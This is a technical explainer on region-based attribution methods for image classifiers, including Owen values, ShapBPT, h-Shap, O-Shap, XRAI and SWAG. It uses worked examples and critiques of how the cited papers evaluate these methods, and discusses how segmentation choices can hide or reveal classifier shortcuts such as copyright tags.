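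- Nullity, also called the dummy axiom: a region that changes nothing in any combination gets zero.

These conditions solve two problems from the previous section. Occlusion gave zero to both of the copyright tags that could substitute for each other. With Shapley values, whichever tag is added first contributes the full four points and the other contributes nothing, so each gets an average of two. For a classifier that needs the complete tag, LIME's weights for the tag's four superpixels added up to only half of the tag's effect. The Shapley value of each superpixel is a quarter of the effect, so the four add up to all of it.

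Shapley values still depend on how many pieces a region is split into. If the segmentation had cut the rest of the wolf picture in two, and the bonus required both halves, four regions would share the bonus and the two halves would together get 0.15 instead of 0.1.

### Why pixels are out of reach

An exact calculation for $d$ regions needs the classifier's output for every combination of visible and hidden regions, which takes $2^d$ runs. Ten regions need 1,024 runs and twenty need about a million. Treating each pixel as a region is impractical even for a tiny image. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021) calculated in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* that an image of 10 by 10 pixels would take tens of trillions of years at one nanosecond per run.

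Grouping pixels into a few regions therefore makes exact Shapley values feasible, but the 49 superpixels of a typical segmentation are far too many. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a random sample of masks, using a weighted regression much like LIME's. The methods below instead systematically leave out most of the combinations.

### The Owen value

The Owen value puts regions into groups and counts only the orders in which the members of each group appear directly after one another. If the snow and the rest of the wolf picture form a group, the animal can no longer come between them, which leaves four of the six orders. The animal comes first in two of these and last in the other two, so its score is the average of 0.2 and 0.5, or 0.35. The snow gets 0.475 and the rest 0.075. Other groupings give other scores:

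| Grouping | A | S | R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Snow with rest | 0.35 | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.9 |
| Animal with snow | 0.275 | 0.475 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Animal with rest | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0.075 | 0.9 |

Every row uses the same classifier and photograph. The region outside the pair gets half of the bonus and each member of the pair gets a quarter, so the rest of the picture scores twice as much in one row as in another. The snow ranks first in every row here, but if the scores were closer, the grouping could change the ranking.

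Grouping can also be an advantage. In *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Fulop (2024) considers a model with two interchangeable features, either of which works together with a third. Each interchangeable feature has a Shapley value of 1/6, and the third has 2/3. When the two interchangeable features are grouped, their values rise to 1/4 each and the third's falls to 1/2, which Fulop considers closer to how the model functions. The same would apply to two copies of a copyright tag if they were in the same group.

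Groups can contain smaller groups, forming a tree with the whole image at the root. Fulop points out that the result is, strictly speaking, a Winter value, but most of the literature on image classifiers calls it an Owen value. A group's total doesn't depend on how the tree subdivides it. For example, if one branch contains exactly the copyright tag, the tag's total stays the same however finely the tree divides the lettering.

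Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, give a recursion for trees in which every group $T$ splits into two parts, $T_1$ and $T_2$. For a pixel $i$ in $T_1$,

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1) & \text{if } T \text{ splits}\\[4pt] \tfrac{1}{|T|}\big[v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)\big] & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

The set $Q$ contains everything already visible and is empty at the root. At each split, the recursion scores $T_1$ once with its sibling $T_2$ visible and once with it hidden, then averages the two scores. At a leaf $T$, it divides the value added by revealing $T$ equally among the $|T|$ pixels. If the snow and the rest are grouped in the wolf example, the animal's score is the average of $v(A) - v(\varnothing) = 0.2$ and $v(A,S,R) - v(S,R) = 0.5$, which is again 0.35.

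### What the recursion costs

Splitting a group takes two new runs of the classifier, one with each part visible, and leaves four cases to continue with, because each part can have its sibling visible or hidden. The number of runs for a balanced tree of depth $d$ therefore follows $a(d) = 4\,a(d-1) + 2$, starting from $a(0)=0$, and the solution is

$$a(d) = \tfrac23\,(4^d - 1).$$

Rashid and colleagues print $4^{d-1}$ in their solution, which cannot be right because the first split would then need no runs of the classifier. They describe the number of runs, $O(4^d)$, as exponential, which is true in terms of the depth $d$. But a balanced tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ leaves, so the number of runs grows only with the square of the number of regions, as the documentation of the software library SHAP also states. For 64 regions, the recursion needs 2,730 runs, plus one each for the full and the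 fully hidden image, compared with about $1.8\times10^{19}$ for exact Shapley values.

The program would still need about 1.7 billion runs for an ordinary input image of 50,176 pixels, which would take a month at the speed Chen and colleagues measured for RISE on a ResNet-101. The user therefore sets a limit of, say, 500 runs. The program starts at the root and keeps splitting whichever group looks most important, using two runs per split. When it reaches the limit, it divides the credit of each unsplit group evenly among that group's pixels.

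Rashid and colleagues write that they split the group with the highest total score. ShapBPT's source code instead uses the absolute size of the change in output, multiplied by the weight of that case in the average, so it also splits groups that lower the score. Under either rule, the program may never split a group in which one part raises the horse score and another lowers it by the same amount, because the group's total is zero.

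### Cutting the image in half: the Partition Explainer and h-Shap

The simplest tree does not depend on the content of the image. SHAP's Partition Explainer builds this tree by starting with the whole image and repeatedly halving each piece along its longer side. To hide an area, it fills it with a fixed value, blurs it, or "inpaints" it, which means filling it in using the surrounding pixels.

Repeated halving takes many splits to reach a small cue. For example, a tag 60 pixels wide and 12 high might sit in the corner of a 224 × 224 pixel image. After seven halvings, the pieces are 28 by 14 pixels, and the tag spans two of them and extends 4 pixels into a third. Fully evaluating one piece at that depth takes $2(2^7-1) = 254$ runs, because the number of cases doubles at every level. A tree that isolated the whole tag after three splits would need only 14 runs.

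h-Shap, the method of Teneggi and colleagues, avoids this growth by discarding unimportant areas early. It divides the image into quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values, which takes only 16 runs. Quadrants that score above a threshold are divided again, with everything outside them hidden, until the pieces reach a minimum size. All pieces that remain get the same score. If there are $n$ possible pieces and $k$ of them matter, the method needs at most $16\,k\log_4 n$ runs, so finding one important piece among 4,096 takes no more than 96.

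The results equal the exact Shapley values only under the strong assumption that the classifier returns 1 whenever at least one important piece is visible, and 0 otherwise. Detecting an infected cell in a blood sample roughly fits this assumption. The wolf example doesn't, since the animal, the snow and the rest score more together than the sum of their separate scores. A copyright tag that triggers "horse" by itself would fit, but h-Shap could miss a tag that only strengthens the evidence from a visible horse. The tag's quadrant might pass the first round, when the horse can still be visible in another quadrant, but in the next round the horse is hidden, so the tag has no effect.

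Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three tasks where they expected the classifier to rely on a known object: crosses among other coloured shapes, malaria parasites in blood cells, and green traffic lights in street scenes. They compared the maps with the objects' outlines using the F1 score, which is high only if a map covers most of the object and little else. h-Shap scored higher than the other Shapley-based methods on all three tasks and ran ten to a hundred times faster. Only Grad-CAM was faster, but its maps were less accurate. When Teneggi and colleagues set the minimum region size to 5 by 5 pixels on the blood samples, the map was no longer useful because the network could not recognise a cell from such a small fragment.

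### ShapBPT: a tree that follows colour

ShapBPT builds its tree from the bottom up. Every pixel starts as its own region, and the program repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance,

$$\mathrm{dist}(T_i,T_j)=\mathrm{clr}^2(T_i,T_j)\cdot \mathrm{area}(T_i,T_j)\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{pr}(T_i,T_j)},$$

until only the whole image is left. All three terms describe the region that the merger would create. For $\mathrm{clr}^2$, the program takes the difference between the highest and lowest value in each colour channel, squares it and adds up the channels. The other terms are the area and the perimeter. The result is a binary partition tree, the "BPT" in the name.

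The area term helps keep small, high-contrast objects in one piece. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 255 and the tag has white letters on a black strip. Merging the letters with the strip gives a colour term of $3\times255^2$, an area of 720 and a perimeter of 144, for a distance of about 1.7 billion. Two adjoining patches of grass, each 100 by 100 pixels, might differ by only 40 in each channel, but their larger area and perimeter raise the distance to about 2.4 billion. The letters and strip therefore merge before the patches of grass do, unless the strip has already merged with the grass around it.

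Rashid and colleagues checked the formula on 100 photographs with a budget of 100 runs. They measured the best overlap (Jaccard index) between the highest-scoring pixels and the object. Removing the colour term reduced this overlap by 24%, and removing the perimeter term reduced it by 4%. They always kept the area term because the tree becomes lopsided without it.

The classifier does not affect this tree, but it determines which branches the program splits once scoring begins. This guided splitting is the main difference from LIME, which cannot refine its superpixels if the first segmentation is poor.

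### How well ShapBPT did

Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with axis-aligned halving, testing both at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. They also included LIME and, where the model allowed, gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM and LRP. The tests covered seven combinations of model and dataset.

| Dataset | Model | Images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50, photographs | ResNet-50 | 574 |
| ImageNet-S50 | Artificial linear model | 574 |
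| ImageNet-S50 | Swin vision transformer | 621 |
| ImageNet-S50 | ViT-Base16 vision transformer | 593 |
| MS-COCO, everyday scenes | YOLO11s object detector | 274 |
| CelebA, faces | Convolutional network | 106, 400 or 436 (the paper gives all three) |
| MVTec, damaged hazelnuts | VAE-GAN anomaly detector | 280 |

The tests used insertion, deletion and two measures of overlap with the object's outline. Averaged over the seven tests, ShapBPT ranked above halving and the other methods, and it beat most of them with only 100 runs. Results on individual tests were less uniform. On the ResNet-50, halving was slightly better than ShapBPT on insertion and worse on deletion, while Grad-CAM had similar overlap scores. The paper presents the scores as box plots, and its significance tests establish that the methods are not all equal, but not that ShapBPT beats the runner-up.

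Overlap with the object is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, a faithful map marks the snow and gets a poor overlap score. Rashid and colleagues included the artificial model for this reason. Its output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible, so the correct explanation is known. On this model, ShapBPT beat halving at every budget, and halving needed far more runs to achieve similar results. But the model is linear, so every grouping gives the same values as the ordinary Shapley formula. The test therefore shows that a tree based on colour finds the object's borders faster. It doesn't show how much the grouping distorts the scores when regions interact.

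In a separate study, 20 graduate students with a machine learning background each looked at four photographs. For each photograph, they ranked four maps by how much the maps helped them understand the prediction.

| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT, 1,000 runs | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME, 1,000 runs | 10% | 2.56 |
| Axis-aligned halving, 1,000 runs | 6% | 3.24 |

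The students clearly preferred ShapBPT to halving ($p = 0.00008$), but its lead over Grad-CAM ($p = 0.079$) and LIME ($p = 0.092$) was not significant at the 5% level. They said they liked the crisp, clean maps. A tree based on colour produces crisp borders for any classifier, including one that relies on the wrong features, so the study provides evidence about the maps' readability but not their faithfulness.

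### O-Shap: a tree that follows the classifier

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that colour is the wrong basis for a tree. They want a segmentation to have the "positive $\mathcal T$-property", which means that if the model assigns a class to a segment, it also assigns that class to every larger segment that contains it. The property fails if, for example, the model assigns "dog" to a segment showing a dog's face but not to a larger grid cell that contains the face and a lot of background.

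O-Shap first outlines small segments using Canny edge detection, which finds sharp changes in brightness. It then runs the classifier on each segment alone, with the rest of the image set to a mean value, and merges neighbouring segments that produce similar outputs. Repeating this produces a tree, usually with four or five levels.

Whether these trees have the required property depends on the classifier as well as the segmentation. Zhou and colleagues' proof that they have it assumes that the output for a merged segment is the average of the outputs for its parts. The wolf classifier violates this assumption: the animal scores 0.2 and the snow 0.4, but together they score 0.6, not 0.3. A more basic problem is that every tree ends with the whole image. If a network recognises a dog from the face alone but labels the full photograph "tennis ball", no tree containing the face as a segment can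 have the property.

Their count of classifier runs is wrong too. For 50 features in a tree with two groups of five subgroups of five features each, they give $2^{2+5+5} = 4{,}096$ runs. One feature alone needs 1,024. Scoring all 50 requires 9,724 different masked images, because at most one group and one subgroup can be partly visible at a time:

$$2^2 + 2\cdot 2\cdot\big[(2^5-2) + 5\cdot 2^4\cdot(2^5-2)\big] = 9{,}724.$$

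This is still a tiny fraction of the $1.1\times10^{15}$ combinations for ungrouped features, so grouping does greatly reduce the computation, as Zhou and colleagues describe.

For the main comparison they used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50 and reported running times instead of a query budget.

| Measure | SHAP | h-Shap | RISE | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with object (mIoU) | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.130 | 0.338 |
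| Share of attribution on object (EBPG) | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.265 | 0.569 |
| Agreement with bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.373 | 0.471 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 5.80 | 2.52 |

O-Shap has a clear lead only on overlap. It is practically level with SHAP on the second measure and well behind on the third. Evaluating a tree down to single pixels would take billions of runs by Zhou and colleagues' own formula, so at 2.5 seconds per image, O-Shap must have scored much coarser regions. Testing their main argument would require comparing O-Shap with the same calculation on a grid or on SLIC superpixels, but they show only example heat maps for that comparison. The heat maps look better for O-Shap, but they don't establish how much the new segmentation contributes.

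### Which axioms survive

If the tree is fixed and the budget is large enough to reach every leaf, the Owen recursion satisfies efficiency, linearity and nullity. It satisfies symmetry only partly, because two regions that contribute equally get equal scores if they are siblings in the tree, but not necessarily if they are in different branches. In the wolf example, the bonus depends equally on all three regions, but the region outside the pair gets twice the share of either region in it.

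Zhou and colleagues consider the loss of ordinary symmetry a benefit and want to weaken nullity as well. They argue that a pixel may have no effect because its neighbours carry the same information, and that nullity would then wrongly give the whole group zero. But such a pixel does have an effect when its neighbours are hidden, so nullity doesn't apply to it. If no pixel in a group had an effect in any combination, revealing them one after another would change nothing, and the group's score should be zero. Their replacement axioms also leave out symmetry between groups, so the Owen value is no longer the only rule that satisfies them.

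A limited budget preserves efficiency exactly, since each split redistributes a group's credit without changing the total. Nullity fails because an irrelevant pixel gets a share of the credit whenever the program stops before separating it from a relevant one. SHAP's *Partition explainer* page accepts this for images, where credit for a connected patch makes sense, but recommends a different method for tables of data. Linearity also fails, because the classifier's outputs determine which groups the program splits. In O-Shap, these outputs also affect the tree itself, so linearity is lost even with an unlimited budget. h-Shap also fails efficiency in general, because its final scores always add up to 1, whatever the classifier's output.

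The failure of nullity matters most when someone is looking for a shortcut. If the budget runs out while the copyright tag and the grass around it are still one group, the map gives both the same colour, although the classifier may ignore the grass. Running the method again with a larger budget can show whether the coloured area shrinks to the tag.

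## How does XRAI turn pixel scores into ranked regions?

XRAI computes a pixel-level map with Integrated Gradients, adds up the pixel scores inside many overlapping segments, and ranks the segments by their score per pixel. Unlike the methods in the last two sections, it never hides a region. The name stands for "eXplanation with Ranked Area Integrals", according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*.

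### Why single pixels are unreliable

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, started from a weak requirement that they call Perturbation-$\epsilon$. Suppose that setting one pixel $x_i$ to zero, with all others unchanged, lowers the output by $\Delta y$. The pixel's score must then satisfy

$$\mathrm{attr}(x_i) \ge \epsilon\,\Delta y$$

for some small positive $\epsilon$. A stricter rule would demand that the score equal the drop exactly. This one only demands that a pixel that matters gets some credit. If removing a pixel raises the output, $\Delta y$ is negative and a score of zero satisfies the inequality, so the axiom as printed only protects evidence in favour of the class.

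The test of the axiom uses images of two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. The classifier is an artificial function that equals 1 at (127, 127). It has random values between 0 and 0.5 at all other points of a 20 by 20 grid, and a smooth surface connects the points. Changing either pixel by one grid step, about 13 brightness levels, brings the output below 0.5 and flips the classification, so both pixels are essential. Plain gradients fail the test because the slope at the peak is zero. More surprisingly, Integrated Gradients sometimes fails too, giving one of the two pixels a score of zero.

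This happens because most of the path from the baseline to the image is far from the peak. An invented function, with pixel values from 0 to 1, has the same problem and is easy to work out by hand:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_2\,\big(1-(x_1-x_2)^2\big)$$

The output is 1 if both pixels are white and 0 if either one is black. As the image fades in from black, the two pixels always have the same value. At every such point, the derivative is 0 with respect to $x_1$ and 1 with respect to $x_2$. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the first pixel 0 and the second pixel 1, although blackening either one would reduce the output to 0. Their Shapley values would be one half each.

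Completeness guarantees that the sum is still correct. In the two-pixel test, Kapishnikov and colleagues report that the scores always add to 1.0. (By their definition of the function, the sum should be 1 minus the output for a black image, which could be anything from 0.5 to 1.) They conclude that a region's total is more reliable than the scores of its individual pixels.

That only helps if the region contains both pixels. If a segment border separates them, one region scores 0 and the other 1, and the problem returns. The test also uses random surfaces instead of trained networks, so it shows that Integrated Gradients can fail this way, but not how often it does so on photographs. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that trained networks may differ in similar ways far from the peak, for example because they started from different random weights.

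### The algorithm

XRAI runs Felzenszwalb's segmentation algorithm on the image six times, with the scale parameter set to 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1200, so that the result depends less on any one setting. Higher values produce larger segments. XRAI drops segments of fewer than 20 pixels and pools the rest, so most pixels belong to about six overlapping segments. It then widens every segment by 5 pixels, because segment borders tend to follow edges in the image and the scores on the two sides of an edge often belong together.

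Separately, it computes a score $A_i$ for every pixel with Integrated Gradients. The ranking starts with an empty mask $M$. In each round, XRAI looks at the part of each remaining segment $s$ that the mask does not yet cover, written $s\setminus M$, and computes its average score:

$$g_s = \frac{\sum_{i\in s\setminus M} A_i}{\mathrm{area}(s\setminus M)}$$

XRAI adds the segment with the highest $g_s$ to the mask and repeats this until the mask covers the image or no segments remain. The order in which segments enter the mask is their ranking, and a user can cut it off at any share of the image's area. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the top 3% of the area showed one bird and the top 10% showed both. In a photograph of a leopard, XRAI added the face first, which was enough for a correct classification, and then the body.

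XRAI keeps ranking regions after the classifier has enough to recognise the object. Kapishnikov and colleagues give the example of a husky in the snow. The husky alone may lead to the correct answer, but it is useful to learn that the snow is also important, which a small set of regions sufficient for that answer could leave out.

### Black and white baselines

With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, so the map for a photograph of a black beetle left out the middle of the beetle and marked bright background pixels instead. XRAI therefore uses both a black and a white baseline. A pixel with brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 is $x$ away from black and $1-x$ away from white, and these distances always add up to 1. The black strip behind a copyright tag's letters can now receive a nonzero score.

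But this doesn't treat all pixels alike, because each distance multiplies an average gradient from a different path. Black and white pixels each get their whole score from the path that starts at the opposite color. The two paths can differ considerably. In O'Reilly's *Explainability for Image Data*, the two baselines produce quite different maps for a photograph of a white cockatoo. The network became confident about 15% of the way to the photograph from black, about 25% of the way from white, and about 90% of the way from random noise.

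Kapishnikov and colleagues considered using several random baselines, but the map would then change from run to run, and the random patterns could create misleading scores.

### A small tag and a large horse

Suppose an image of 1,000 pixels contains a horse, a copyright tag and a background. Segmenting it at different scales produces four segments, including a large one that covers both the horse and the tag. The pixel scores are attributions for the classifier's raw "horse" score, and the example ignores the 5 pixels by which XRAI widens each segment.

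| Segment | Pixels | Sum of scores | Score per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Horse | 400 | 12 | 0.03 |
| Tag and horse | 500 | 17 | 0.034 |
| Background | 500 | −1 | −0.002 |

XRAI adds the tag first. The uncovered part of the combined segment is then just the horse, so the two remaining segments that contain the horse tie at 0.03, and it doesn't matter which one XRAI adds next. XRAI adds the background last because, although many of its pixels may have high scores, the positive and negative scores nearly cancel out.

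The combined segment could not have ranked first, because its average score per pixel lies between the tag's and the horse's. A large segment can rank first only if no smaller segment isolates the part with the highest score per pixel.

Ranking by density helps find small artefacts. The horse's total is more than twice the tag's, so ranking by total would put the horse first, but the top 10% of XRAI's map contains only the tag. Someone who looks only at that 10% could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the tag. The horse accounts for 12 of the 16 points, so the totals are worth checking too.

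The tag's rank also depends on having a segment that fits it. If every segment that contains the tag also includes 300 pixels of grass that score zero, the density falls to 5/400, or 0.0125, and the horse ranks first. Widening the segments also lowers the density. If the added pixels score zero, a tag of 60 by 12 pixels that grows from 720 pixels to about 1,500 loses about half its density, while a patch of 200 by 100 pixels loses only about 13%. A cue of fewer than 20 pixels has no segment of its own.

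Ranking by density penalizes shortcuts that cover a large area. If the background were snow with a total attribution of 6, it would contribute more than the tag but still rank last because its density would be only 0.012 per pixel.

Kapishnikov and colleagues explain in a footnote that their reported results use another version of the gain, which replaces $s\setminus M$ with $s\cup M$, the whole mask including the new segment. This version ranks segments by the density the whole mask would have after adding each one. Suppose 20 pixels of the background form a segment with a total of zero. Once the tag is in the mask, adding this background segment gives a density of 5/120, or 0.042, while adding the horse gives 17/500, or 0.034. The background segment therefore ranks above the horse, although it contributes nothing. According to the footnote, the version with $s\setminus M$ can produce better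 results, and this example suggests one reason.

### How negative scores cancel a competing class

A photograph of a cat and a dog shows why XRAI keeps the signs of the pixel scores. A plain gradient map for "cat" marks both animals, because changing the dog's pixels also changes the cat probability. In the Integrated Gradients map, both animals contain positive and negative scores, but the scores add up to a positive total inside the box around the cat and a negative total inside the box around the dog. XRAI therefore ranks the cat high and the dog low.

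Kapishnikov and colleagues use completeness to explain the dog's negative score. In their example, adding the cat to an empty image raises the cat probability from about 0 to 1.0, and then adding the dog lowers it to 0.6, so the dog should get −0.4. However, completeness only requires the two scores to add up to 0.6. If the dog were added first, the cat probability would stay at about 0, and adding the cat would then raise it by 0.6. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.8 for the cat and −0.2 for the dog. Integrated Gradients reveals both animals together, and its split may differ from all of these. The example makes a negative score for the dog plausible, but completeness does not guarantee it.

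The dog's negative attribution also depends on the use of probabilities. The dog may lower the cat probability only by raising the raw "dog" score, so its attribution for the raw "cat" score might be near zero.

XRAI can also hide a tag that raises the horse output if the tag shares a segment with a fence that lowers it, because their scores can cancel, as they can in ShapBPT. A tag that lowers the horse output goes to the bottom of the ranking, where people are unlikely to look for it.

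### What XRAI inherits from Integrated Gradients

Adding up scores within a segment can average out random noise, but it does not correct errors that shift the whole segment's scores in the same direction. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) describes XRAI as a way to reduce the effect of outliers and presents a method for improving the pixel map itself. The guided method reveals the least important pixels first, rather than fading in all pixels at the same rate. In an example with a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot.

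XRAI also inherits the dependence on the baseline and the number of steps. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that a different baseline may significantly change the scores and their interpretation, and that more steps can change the scores dramatically. Google's service accepts 1 to 100 steps, and Google Cloud recommends starting at 50 and adding more until the scores sum to the difference in output within the desired error. According to O'Reilly's chapter, some applications need a few thousand steps to get within 5%, far above the service's limit.

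Scores can pass this check without being right. The scores of 0 and 1 for the invented two-pixel function pass it exactly. Google Cloud also writes that its attribution methods approximate the Shapley value and that more steps make the approximation more precise. For the two-pixel function, no number of steps brings the scores closer to the Shapley values, which are one half each.

How well an XRAI map reflects what the network has learned depends partly on the pixel map. Kapishnikov and colleagues trained one network on handwritten digits with correct labels and another with random labels. With black and white baselines, Integrated Gradients highlighted the digit's pixels for the first network and scattered pixels for the second. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a visual comparison on a very simple task. As with ShapBPT, the crisp borders in an XRAI map come from the segmentation,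 so they are not evidence of faithfulness.

Other problems come from the segmentation. Google Cloud advises against using XRAI on low-contrast images such as X-rays and recommends plain Integrated Gradients instead, probably because Felzenszwalb's algorithm needs differences in colour or brightness to find borders. A bright metal token on an X-ray may still get its own segment, but a faint shadow probably won't.

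### SWAG: averaging gradients over superpixels

*SWAG* (superpixels weighted by average gradients), by Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, is a simpler and much faster way to pool pixel scores. It divides the image into about 300 superpixels with SLIC and computes a Guided Backprop map. Each pixel's score is the largest absolute value among its three colour channels, and each superpixel's score is the average over its pixels. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Because the superpixels do not overlap, SWAG does not need greedy selection.

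SWAG's scores are very different from XRAI's because taking absolute values stops positive and negative evidence from canceling. In the horse example, suppose the background's total of −1 consists of +24 and −25. Averaging the absolute values gives 49/500, or 0.098 per pixel, so the background would rank above a tag whose pixels all have positive scores. SWAG's scores therefore don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

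Hartley and colleagues also changed how SLIC forms its superpixels, because an algorithm that follows only colour may split a region that matters to the network. To SLIC's usual difference in colour, $d_c$, and distance in the image, $d_s$, they added the difference in gradient strength, $d_g$:

$$D = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2+\left(\frac{d_g}{w_g}\right)^2}$$

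A larger constant $w$ gives its part less influence. Another version leaves out colour, so the superpixels depend only on the gradient map and position in the image. In both versions, an error in the gradient map affects the borders of the regions as well as their scores.

They compared the methods on ImageNet photographs with the deletion test, in which a lower score is better.

| Method | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Seconds per image, ResNet-50 |
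|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.105 | 0.137 | 30.57 |
| SWAG, ordinary superpixels | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.18 |
| SWAG, colour and gradient | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.18 |
| SWAG, gradient only | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| Guided Backprop, single pixels | 0.051 | 0.074 | not given |

Across four datasets and two networks, SWAG with ordinary superpixels beat XRAI in seven of eight comparisons, although the difference on the bird dataset was only 0.001 or 0.002. SWAG with gradient-only superpixels beat XRAI in all eight. The gradient-only superpixels also helped LIME. With 50 superpixels on the ResNet-50, they improved its deletion score to 0.099, from 0.126 with ordinary SLIC.

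These results depend heavily on Guided Backprop. When Hartley and colleagues replaced it with ordinary gradients, SWAG's score on the ResNet-50 worsened from 0.119 to 0.190. A simple edge detector that ignores the network scored 0.188, and random noise scored 0.210. But Guided Backprop maps look much the same for every class, and SWAG cannot recover the missing class information. If SWAG marks a copyright tag, the tag may be important to "horse", to "cow" or to neither.

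### XRAI in current software

The most direct way to run XRAI is with the *Saliency Library* from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR). Kapishnikov and colleagues cite it as their implementation. Its core package works with any machine-learning framework. The user writes a function that runs the model on a batch of images and returns the gradients, and the library does the rest. A separate package supports models in the older TensorFlow 1. The code was last changed in March 2024, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. The paper's footnote refers readers to this code for details of the two gain functions, so anyone comparing a new map with the published results should check which gain the installed version uses.

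Google Cloud's version also uses black and white baselines and Felzenszwalb's segmentation. It can smooth the gradients with SmoothGrad, or use a heavily blurred copy of the image as the baseline instead of a black image. With a blurred baseline, black pixels can receive a score, but any pixel whose colour barely changes when the image is blurred gets a score close to zero. The middle of a large, uniform patch of snow could therefore be missing from the map, even if the classifier relies on it.

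## How far does the answer depend on how regions are cut out and filled in?

All region methods need borders between regions, and removal methods also need something to replace the hidden pixels. Either choice can move a shortcut from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

### Regions that do not fit the cue

Suppose the effects of different parts of a picture on the "horse" score add up, with the copyright tag contributing 3 points and a hoof next to it contributing 1. If each has its own region, the tag ranks first. If a border instead splits the tag in half and puts one half in the same region as the hoof, that region scores 2.5 and the other half of the tag scores 1.5. The top region now contains a hoof, so a viewer could easily conclude that the classifier relies on the horse's legs.

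Very large regions are more likely to combine things with opposite effects, which can cancel, like those of the tag and the fence in XRAI. Regions can also be too small. If the segmentation cuts the tag into thirty pieces, hiding any one piece leaves the text legible, so the score hardly changes and no piece looks important.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, found a shortcut that superpixels obscure. They used RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories such as invoices and letters. Many of the documents carry an identification code that gives away the category, and an earlier study they cite found that such codes affect 25 to 50% of predictions. Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the documents and explained 60 of its predictions with LIME, once using SLIC superpixels and once using boxes that text-recognition software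 had drawn around each piece of text. The box containing the code ranked first in 15 documents. When they used SLIC on the same 15, the code was among the top five regions in only five, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39.

Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to the size of the superpixels, which merge the code with the paper around it. Size can't be the whole explanation, because LIME scores a region by its total effect, and adding paper that has no effect would not change the total. But they filled hidden regions with black, and a black patch on white paper may well have an effect of its own. Some superpixel boundaries also split the code, which divides its score among several regions. The comparison somewhat favours text boxes, because the text-box ranking determined which 15 documents to examine.

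### Other superpixels and hand-drawn regions

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) published an early comparison of superpixel algorithms in LIME, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 correctly classified infected cells, they used the Jaccard index to compare LIME's top superpixel with the area a person had marked as relevant.

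| Algorithm | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

Quickshift groups pixels that are close in colour and position. Compact-Watershed grows compact regions from chosen starting points. Schallner and colleagues tuned every algorithm except the default Quickshift to maximise this overlap, so the table partly shows how well each one can fit small, round parasites. Overlaps of 0.96 and 0.98 with a hand-marked area are surprisingly high, and the paper doesn't explain whether pixels outside both areas count as agreement. Like ShapBPT's overlap scores, these numbers are weak evidence of faithfulness.

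Schallner and colleagues also planned to compare the algorithms on photographs of healthy and stressed tobacco plants. With only 81 stressed plants among 700 images, the network reached 91% accuracy in training but 50% on the test set. They stopped there, so they have no superpixel results for tobacco.

*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user draw regions by hand or upload outlines. It then divides the areas inside and outside the outline into superpixels separately, so no superpixel can cross the outline. The user can also recolour, reshape, move or remove the outlined area and compare the predictions.

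Hryniewska and colleagues tried hand-drawn regions on a skin-lesion classifier with an accuracy of 64.6% over seven classes. The classifier gave one photograph a 55% probability of showing a harmless mole. After they removed the hairs from the picture, this fell to 34% and melanoma, a cancer, became the top answer. They describe the effect as not drastic, but it changed the diagnosis. The edit itself may have caused some of the change, because the software has to generate the skin under the hairs. Drawing by hand also limits a shortcut search, because a person has to suspect a cue before outlining it.

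### Regions from Segment Anything

Segment Anything (SAM), a segmentation model from Meta, outlines objects and their parts in most photographs without naming them. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) used SAM's segments in LIME and compared them with segments from four older algorithms, adjusted to produce similar numbers of regions. They hid the regions that LIME highlighted in 100 images and checked whether the prediction of the network EfficientNetB4 changed. It changed for 72 images with SAM, 44 with Watershed, 43 with Felzenszwalb, 39 with SLIC and 33 with Quickshift. The highlighted regions covered 17% of the image with SAM and 15% with SLIC, so their size probably explains little of the gap between those two.

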